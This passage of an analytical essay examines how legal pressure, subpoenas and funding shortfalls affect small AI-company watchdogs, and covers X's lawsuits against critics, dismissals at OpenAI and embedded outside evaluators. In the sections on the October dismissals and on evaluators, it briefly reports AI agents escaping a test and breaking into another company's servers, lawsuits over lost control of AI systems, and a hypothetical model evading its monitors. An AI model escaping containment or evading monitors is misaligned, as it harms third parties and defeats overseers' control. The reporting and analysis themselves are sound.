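It is less clear whether the attention brought in money. Neither group appears to have published figures for donations after October 2025. Encode grew from three full-time employees that month to ten named staff by August 2026, as one would expect if publicity had attracted donors. But the passage of SB 53 would also have attracted them, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund evaluators behind Encode's large 2025 recommendation had probably formed their opinions before most people heard about the subpoenas.

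Publicity also did harm, if Johnston is right that it scared off insurers. And it could help the recipients while discouraging others. A donor who admired Calvin's account might donate to Encode, but the director of another small charity might read it and decide to write about a different company.

### X Corp.'s lawsuits against its critics

The effects of legal pressure are much better documented at two larger nonprofits that criticized X, the social network Musk bought in 2022, when it was called Twitter. X's owner, X Corp., sued both.

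The first was the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which studies hate and misinformation online. X sued it in July 2023, accusing it of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, according to Kolodny in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supported CCDH in court, says X also accused the group of breaking its terms of service by collecting data automatically. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024. Roth reported that Breyer found X's motivation "evident" and wrote that the lawsuit was about punishing CCDH for its speech. X appealed, and it is unclear how the appeal ended.

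CCDH won in the trial court in about eight months. Media Matters, a left-leaning nonprofit that monitors conservative media, has fared much worse. On November 16, 2023, it reported that ads for Apple, IBM and other companies had appeared on X beside pro-Nazi posts. Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit," and X sued in Texas four days after the report.

Texas and Missouri then investigated Media Matters and demanded documents from it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, did the same in May 2025. X's subsidiaries also sued in Ireland and Singapore, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026).

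Media Matters ran up about $15 million in legal fees over 20 months, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Top Liberal Group Falls Into Crisis* (2025). That averages about $750,000 a month, more than ten times what the Midas Project took in during all of 2024. The total includes fees from government investigations as well as Musk's lawsuits, so X's lawsuits alone cost less.

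Media Matters laid off a dozen people in May 2024, Fortune (2024) reported. It laid off more in 2026, after its president, Angelo Carusone, warned staff of a possible budget shortfall, according to *Media Matters’ Musk Mayhem* (Darcy, 2026). The Advocate, summarizing the Times investigation, reported that the group had lost major donors and considered closing. Settlement talks collapsed after Musk's side demanded a full retraction, the group's assets and its dissolution.

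The same investigation found that Media Matters had scaled back its criticism of Musk and the FTC, according to Fox News (2025). The record of the Midas Project and Encode includes no such effect on their output.

Media Matters has done better in court against governments than against X. Federal judges blocked demands from Texas and Missouri because they were probably retaliation for its reporting, and another judge blocked the FTC's demand in August 2025. The FTC withdrew its demand in April 2026, a week after an appeals court heard arguments, and the court dismissed the appeal on May 4.

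X's cases have continued. Media Matters persuaded a California judge to halt the foreign lawsuits, but an appeals court overturned that order in December 2025 because the group had waited too long to request it (Bloomberg Law, *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters*, 2025). In April 2026 the Texas judge ordered Media Matters to give X its employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*, 2026). The difference is partly due to the First Amendment, which binds officials directly, but not companies.

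X also won an order for the name and address of every Media Matters donor, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Media Matters* (2024). An appeals court suspended the order in October 2024, citing the breadth of the requests and the risk that people would harass the donors (600 Camp, *X on discovery requests about donors*, 2024). It is unclear how that appeal ended.

At the appeal hearing, a judge asked whether the trial court had treated Media Matters as having waived its First Amendment protection by missing discovery deadlines, Courthouse News reported. Media Matters' lawyer replied that a party can lose such a right only by giving it up intentionally. If missed deadlines can waive the protection, a one-person watchdog could lose it for its donors through paperwork mistakes.

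A lawsuit can also end too late to help the defendant. The Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an advertisers' group, closed in August 2024, days after X sued over an alleged advertising boycott. Almost two years later, X agreed to stop pursuing its claims against the trade body that had run the group, according to Law360's *X, Ad Group End Fight Over Alleged Ad Boycott Scheme*.

### Why a lawsuit does more damage than a subpoena

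A defendant has to answer a lawsuit in court, not just send a letter, or it will probably lose by default. If it loses at trial, it may owe damages. The plaintiff can keep the case going for years and offer to end it on harsh terms. X's lawsuit against Media Matters gave Musk's side a way to demand that the group dissolve.

Encode faced much less legal pressure than Media Matters. It could refuse in writing to give OpenAI documents, then wait. Even if OpenAI had gone to court and won, Encode would have had to hand over the documents but not pay damages. Media Matters spent at least 150 times as much on legal bills as Calvin thought Encode had saved by having free counsel.

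A demand for documents can change a group's behavior even if nobody enforces it. The best evidence is the sworn statements that Media Matters filed in its case against Texas. Like OpenAI, the Texas attorney general needed a court order to force the group to comply, and he hadn't sought one. Eric Hananoki, who wrote the article about X, swore that his editors had declined to publish two of his later articles, and that he had stopped pitching related ideas and had left relevant details out of other pieces. An executive said that staff had become unwilling to discuss the subject internally and that outside groups were working with Media Matters less.

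The FTC's demand had similar effects, according to statements summarized in the D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025). Some of the group's former partners stopped communicating with it entirely. Its editors took extra care with any article that mentioned the FTC and held back from covering the agency's conditions for a merger of two advertising companies.

This is unusually good evidence because it identifies specific articles and a specific subject that the group avoided. The people who swore to it wanted to win their case, but lying under oath would have been risky, and the trial judges believed them. The FTC argued that Media Matters had harmed itself. The appeals court had already rejected that argument in the Texas case, where it thought the group was reasonable to avoid creating documents it might have to hand over.

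One judge in the Texas case, Karen Henderson, did not think the chilling effect alone was enough to show harm, but she agreed that the investigation had damaged the group's relationships, Courthouse News reported. A court can verify lost partnerships more easily than unwritten articles, because it can ask the partners.

Johnston and Calvin could also have reacted to OpenAI's subpoenas by writing less down and talking to fewer people. But they were under less pressure than Media Matters. OpenAI couldn't investigate them for breaking the law, as Texas could, and it wasn't suing them at the same time. A subpoena also normally covers only documents that already exist, so once discovery closed, OpenAI would have had no easy way to demand new ones. It therefore makes sense that only the effect on Media Matters was visible.

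### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

Watchdogs also depend on people inside the companies, who have more to lose than an outside critic does. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish.

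At the start of October 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported that three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had left. On October 9 OpenAI said it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

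The researchers disagreed. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had itself brought METR in to investigate a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

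Dent (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* that the researchers warned the firings could have a chilling effect on employees. They wrote that they feared the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had already damaged its culture of open disagreement.

OpenAI has not said exactly what the three did, so outsiders can't judge who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and a researcher can break a confidentiality rule for good reasons or by accident. But employees can become more cautious even if they don't believe Korbak, because they may worry about doing the same thing if they don't know what he did wrong.

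The effect on watchdogs could be larger than on METR, because OpenAI had invited METR in, while nobody at the company has permission to brief the Midas Project. An employee who thinks Korbak lost his job over conversations with an approved evaluator would expect to be fired too for calling Johnston. SB 53 offers limited help, because its whistleblower protections cover reports to government authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not tips to a nonprofit.

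As of early December 2026, only two months after the dismissals, there was no evidence that OpenAI's employees had stopped talking to outsiders. A drop in confidential tips would be visible mainly to the people who used to receive them. OpenAI can't fire former employees, but they may still worry about confidentiality agreements, or about Johnston being subpoenaed for their names.

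## Why some watchdogs last and others stop

A watchdog persists if it keeps monitoring developers and publishing what it finds. Staying legally registered is much easier, since a very small US charity with no staff can do so by filing a short online form each year. A website can also stay up long after its owner has stopped updating it.

Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, a directory entry for Zach Stein-Perlman's newsletter, still described the newsletter as active and weekly in June 2026, nine months after the last of its 20 issues. A better test of whether a group is still active is to compare the time since its last update with its usual pace. A weekly newsletter that has missed more than 60 issues has stopped, but a few months without an update mean little for a group that publishes one set of ratings a year.

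### Where the four groups stood in late 2026

| Group | Latest known work | Known staff | Monitoring in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch | Newsletter, September 2025 | None since Stein-Perlman stopped | Stopped |
| The Midas Project | Allegation against OpenAI, September 2026 | One employee in 2025, plus volunteers | Continuing |
| SaferAI | Ratings of twelve companies, December 2025 | Several department heads in early 2025 | Unclear |
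| Encode | Campaign for Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026 | Ten people on its website in August 2026 | Continuing, mainly on legislation |

None of the four appears to have published its income for 2026.

AI Lab Watch is the only one that has clearly stopped, and Stein-Perlman does not seem to have given a public reason. Its scorecard lapsed, and so did AI Safety Claims Analysis, a site Stein-Perlman was building in 2025 about the tests that companies run for dangerous capabilities. Stein-Perlman described it on AI Lab Watch as "approximately the only analysis" of those tests and tentatively planned to extend it to the companies' safeguards. No one appears to have taken over either site.

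Larger institutions abandon trackers too. In May 2026, Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) retired PARAT, a tool that had tracked AI publications, patents and hiring at hundreds of companies. According to ETO's *Saying goodbye to ORCA and PARAT*, the underlying data would stay available but would never extend past October 14, 2025. Researchers therefore can't use it to monitor what companies are doing now.

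The Midas Project is still monitoring OpenAI. In September 2026 it said the company had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for the danger of losing control of its models. The allegation concerned the Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). It was at least the second time that year that the group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

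The Midas Project's website did not reliably show how active the group was. In March 2026 its home page still described OpenAI's restructuring as "upcoming", five months after OpenAI had completed it. The page also said that most campaign participants are unpaid volunteers. Volunteers can sign petitions and spread the word, but it is unclear whether any of them could run the group if Tyler Johnston left.

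Encode was still growing in August, but SaferAI's status is less clear. The longest gap between its published sets of ratings was nine months, and if it has published none since December 2025, the current gap is about a year. That could be a sign of trouble, or its staff could just have been busy with standards and policy work. There is no report that SaferAI has closed.

### How long the money lasts

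A group's runway is its cash divided by its monthly spending. In late 2024, The Midas Project had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, which Johnston expected to last about a year. That implies spending of roughly $4,200 a month.

Suppose the group had then received a $30,000 legal bill, which is in line with what legal help can cost a subpoenaed nonprofit. That would have left $20,000 and cut the runway from twelve months to just under five. Johnston would have had to look for new money at once while still dealing with the legal problem.

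A late grant could have done the same damage. If the $50,000 included the $31,000 from Jaan Tallinn's fund and that money had not yet arrived, the group had only $19,000 to spend. That would have covered four and a half months of operations, but not the legal bill.

The twelve months also depended on very low costs. The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, spent about $13,300 a month per staff member. At that rate, $50,000 would have kept one person working for less than four months. A founder who accepts a small salary makes the money last longer, but the group will need much more if it has to replace that founder.

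Growth doesn't necessarily make a group safer. Ten people at the Center's rate would cost $1.6 million a year, and the $516,000 that Tallinn's fund recommended for Encode in 2025 would cover about four months of that. Encode may pay less, and it probably has other donors. But a group that hires after a good year takes on salaries it must pay every year, while most of its donors have promised nothing beyond the current grant.

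Johnston told Manifund that he might rather close the Midas Project than keep it at its 2024 size indefinitely, because he thought companies would ignore campaigns below a certain scale. If there were no clear signs of impact, the group would consider closing or moving to a related issue. A very small watchdog may therefore close before long even if a funder gives it just enough to keep operating.

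### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy ran out of money and closed in 2025. It had lobbied Congress for a law that would make developers submit to safety audits and let a new government office block a model if the audit was inadequate. Although it was not strictly a watchdog, it shared many donors with the watchdogs, and its director explained its finances in unusual detail.

In May 2025 the director, Jason Green-Lowe, publicly appealed for donations. The group needed $133,000 a month and had about $150,000 left, enough for one more month. Salaries and health insurance for its ten staff took up more than 90% of the budget. Green-Lowe had considered cutting jobs but thought the group needed nearly all its staff to lobby effectively.

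A year earlier, donors had been writing six-figure checks after half-hour video calls. Green-Lowe estimated that recruiting an employee took about 80 hours and raising the money for that person's salary took one hour. The group hired as fast as it could find good people and reached ten staff in January 2025, but its funding then fell by more than half.

Eight funders turned the group down, including Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund. According to Green-Lowe, none offered a specific criticism of its work. Some said they had found more promising uses for their money. Others no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, or had heard from third parties that the group was not worth funding.

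A grant from Tallinn's fund might still have come, but probably not until September or October, and the group would have needed over $500,000 to keep its whole staff through the summer. The Center does not appear on the fund's published list of 2025 recommendations.

Readers of the appeal suggested other explanations. One, who worked in government relations, said that press coverage linking AI safety groups to their funders, such as Politico's, had made it riskier for prominent donors to support work on federal policy. This reader did not know whether the coverage had affected any donor's decision. Another suspected that funders with money in AI companies avoid groups that might slow those companies down, but was not confident of this and pointed out that Tallinn had funded the Center despite his stake in Anthropic.

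At least one major donor seems to have had doubts about this particular group, not about lobbying. In 2025, besides its large award to Encode, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another group that works on federal policy. If bad press had scared donors away from political work in general, other advocacy groups should have suffered too. Tallinn may be a special case, though, because the press had already named him many times.

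The departure of Thomas Larsen, a co-founder who was well connected among AI safety donors, may have contributed. He left in spring 2024, less than a year after the Center started. Green-Lowe said that Larsen had found political change harder than expected and wanted to do research and writing. Some readers thought donors had trusted Larsen more than the Center. If they were right, the Center depended too much on one person, as a one-person website does, even though it had ten people.

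The funders do not seem to have answered Green-Lowe in public. According to Green-Lowe, one major donor described trying to estimate how much good a group's proposed laws would do and how close they had come to passing. The Center was bound to do badly on the second measure because it was asking a Congress that passed very few laws to pass one of the strictest AI bills anyone had drafted. Green-Lowe argued that a bill with a small chance of passing can still be the best bet if it would do much more good than the alternatives. A donor could reasonably take either side of this disagreement without being frightened or biased.

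Green-Lowe denied that the group had planned badly. But it had used one good year of donations to expand without building a reserve, and it had no guaranteed income for the next year. A group that spent the same money on five people instead of ten would have had twice as long to find new donors.

### Money, legal pressure and the founder's choice

The Center for AI Policy closed for lack of money. AI Lab Watch almost certainly stopped for another reason, since Tallinn's fund had recommended a large grant for it in the same year, and Stein-Perlman, who had started the site with no funding, could have kept it going cheaply. Most likely, he chose to do something else.

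That choice may have had something to do with how little the site seemed to achieve. In the newsletter's last issue, Stein-Perlman wrote that strong regulation was "not on the table" and that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act seemed too weak to matter much, though experts Stein-Perlman trusted were more hopeful. Those views could have led Stein-Perlman to decide that grading companies was no longer the best use of time, but Stein-Perlman does not appear to have said so.

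As far as the public record shows, legal pressure has not closed any of the seven groups OpenAI is known to have subpoenaed, but the advertisers' alliance shut down after X sued it.

Two closures are too few to establish a pattern, and the causes overlap. A $30,000 legal bill would have equaled about a week of the Center for AI Policy's normal spending, but seven months of the Midas Project's. The danger of legal pressure therefore depends a lot on how much money a group already has. Tiredness also matters, because a founder who has spent a month with lawyers and another month asking for grants may take a job elsewhere. The official reason for closing would then be that the founder had moved on.

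### Ways to make watchdogs last longer

Small donors offer the most independence. No single small donor can close a group by leaving, and few own large stakes in a developer. Ekō, the campaign group that OpenAI also subpoenaed, says small donors supply more than 70% of its funds. About 420 people giving $10 a month each could have covered the Midas Project's 2024 budget. That is roughly 4% of the more than 10,000 people who signed the open letter to OpenAI.

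Getting even 4% of petition signers to pay every month is difficult, though, and Ekō built its large membership over years of campaigning on many subjects. Dependence on small donors also gives a group a reason to start disputes that make good fundraising emails. A careful comparison of two versions of a safety policy may be more useful but is unlikely to raise much money.

An endowment, money invested to fund a group from its returns, would protect a watchdog from changes in its donors' priorities. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defended one of the nonprofits that X sued, started in 2016 with endowment commitments of $50 million from Columbia University and the Knight Foundation. Spending 4% of a $50 million endowment each year would provide $2 million annually. At that rate, the Midas Project would have needed an endowment of $1.25 million to cover its 2024 costs, and the Center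 for AI Policy would have needed $40 million.

Few donors will give a group with one employee enough money for an endowment. Many AI safety donors also think the next few years will be decisive, so they would rather pay for work now than fund a small annual income forever. And an endowment in an ordinary stock fund would include shares in Google and Microsoft, which would give the watchdog a financial stake in the companies it monitors.

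A pooled fund combines gifts from many donors and lets independent managers choose the recipients. If the managers keep the donors' names from grantees, a watchdog can't soften a report to please an investor it doesn't know is funding it. The Long-Term Future Fund already works partly this way, because its managers decide on grants instead of its individual donors. But pooling transfers the donors' power to the managers, and this fund was one of the eight funders that turned down the Center for AI Policy. Grantees can also often guess who the biggest donors are. Hiding the names would leave readers knowing less than they do now, because a watchdog can't disclose donors it doesn't know about. To inform readers, the fund would have to publish the names of donors with stakes in developers, which would also reveal them to grantees.

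To cover legal costs, watchdogs could share a defense fund. Reporters Shield, which started in 2023, charges member news organizations an annual fee and defends them against lawsuits meant to silence them. A similar program for AI watchdogs could keep a lawyer on call to send the written objection that stops most subpoenas. This would be particularly valuable to the Midas Project, because Field reported that insurers had refused to cover it.

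The members could all need help at once. If twenty groups each paid $5,000 a year, the fund would have $100,000, enough for three $30,000 cases. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven groups within a few months, and defending them at that rate would have cost at least $210,000. One lawyer could have handled the similar subpoenas together for less, but a single serious lawsuit would still have emptied the fund. The fund would therefore need a wealthy backer, and its members would come to depend on that backer. Reporters Shield itself began with money from the US government's foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025.

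Courts can also make the sender of a subpoena pay the recipient's costs, as in *Legal Voice v. Stormans*, but only after a judge has ordered the recipient to produce documents. The recipient still has to cover those costs first and wait for the court, which a watchdog with five months of funding left may be unable to do. Legislators could improve on this by making companies pay a small nonprofit's reasonable costs from the day it receives a subpoena. But a group with relevant evidence could then run up the company's bill by resisting a fair request.

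A shared lawyer is probably the best value of these measures for a very small group, because it deals with the sudden cost such a group can least afford. None of the measures would have kept AI Lab Watch going. For a one-person project, the most useful protection is a second person who knows how the work is done and has agreed to take over. Johnston said in 2024 that a second full-time employee would help him more than anything else.

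### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. If these evaluators can do the watchdogs' job better, it may not matter much whether small groups such as the Midas Project survive.

Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

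OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These evaluators can find things that no outside watchdog could. SaferAI can score only what a company has written down, and the Midas Project usually has to wait for a company to publish something or miss a deadline. Someone with an employee's access can look at models before release and check whether staff follow the written rules. With that access, Stein-Perlman could have tested the companies' claims directly for AI Safety Claims Analysis instead of judging them from public reports.

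But the developers chose these evaluators. Both companies were already calling for external safety checks in September while developing private oversight systems, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026), and it was unclear who would regulate the most dangerous models. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have it there, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiner, who works for the government.

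Green-Lowe identified this weakness in 2025, arguing that voluntary evaluators have little bargaining power because no law requires a company to use them. Companies could limit them to early versions of a model or rush their work. The new agreements give evaluators better access but no more bargaining power. An evaluator who expects to lose access after a harsh report has much the same reason for caution as a watchdog that expects to lose a grant.

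Redaction rights are reasonable up to a point, since a report could otherwise reveal trade secrets or explain how to misuse a model, but readers can't judge a passage they never see. Suppose METR found that a model had evaded its monitors in 3 of 50 tests, and the company removed the details of how. Readers would still learn the important fact unless the company removed the number as well. Evaluators could reduce this problem by marking every redaction, giving the general reason for it, and stating whether it changed their conclusions. A delay can do as much harm as a redaction if the report appears after the company has released the model.

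The evaluators have the same funding problem. Tallinn's fund recommended $548,000 for METR in 2025, $428,000 of it as a pledge to match other donors' gifts. Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, is therefore also a donor to the group inside Anthropic. METR is larger than the Midas Project and can probably replace his money more easily, but readers have the same reason to know about the connection.

Much of what watchdogs do would also fall outside an evaluator's scope. A watchdog can notice that OpenAI has not published a risk assessment, object to its restructuring, or trace who paid for a fake news site without access to a model. OpenAI would have little reason to invite METR to investigate its lobbying. After the October dismissals at OpenAI, even an approved evaluator can't count on employees speaking freely.

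A state can demand much more than either kind of outsider because it can sue and seek internal records through discovery. Linford (2026), in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*, reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16 over 80 incidents in which the company had lost control of its AI systems, including the July breach of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI can't end the case by withdrawing an invitation. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the attorney general's staff have many other companies to watch.

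The evaluators could replace some of the watchdogs' technical work, particularly the kind that AI Lab Watch tried to do from public documents. They would struggle to replace the Midas Project, because a developer's agreement with an evaluator is itself a promise that the developer could weaken. If OpenAI narrowed an evaluator's access or kept asking for delays, the evaluator might not be free to explain why its reports had stopped. An outside group tracking the reports OpenAI had promised could at least point out that one was missing.
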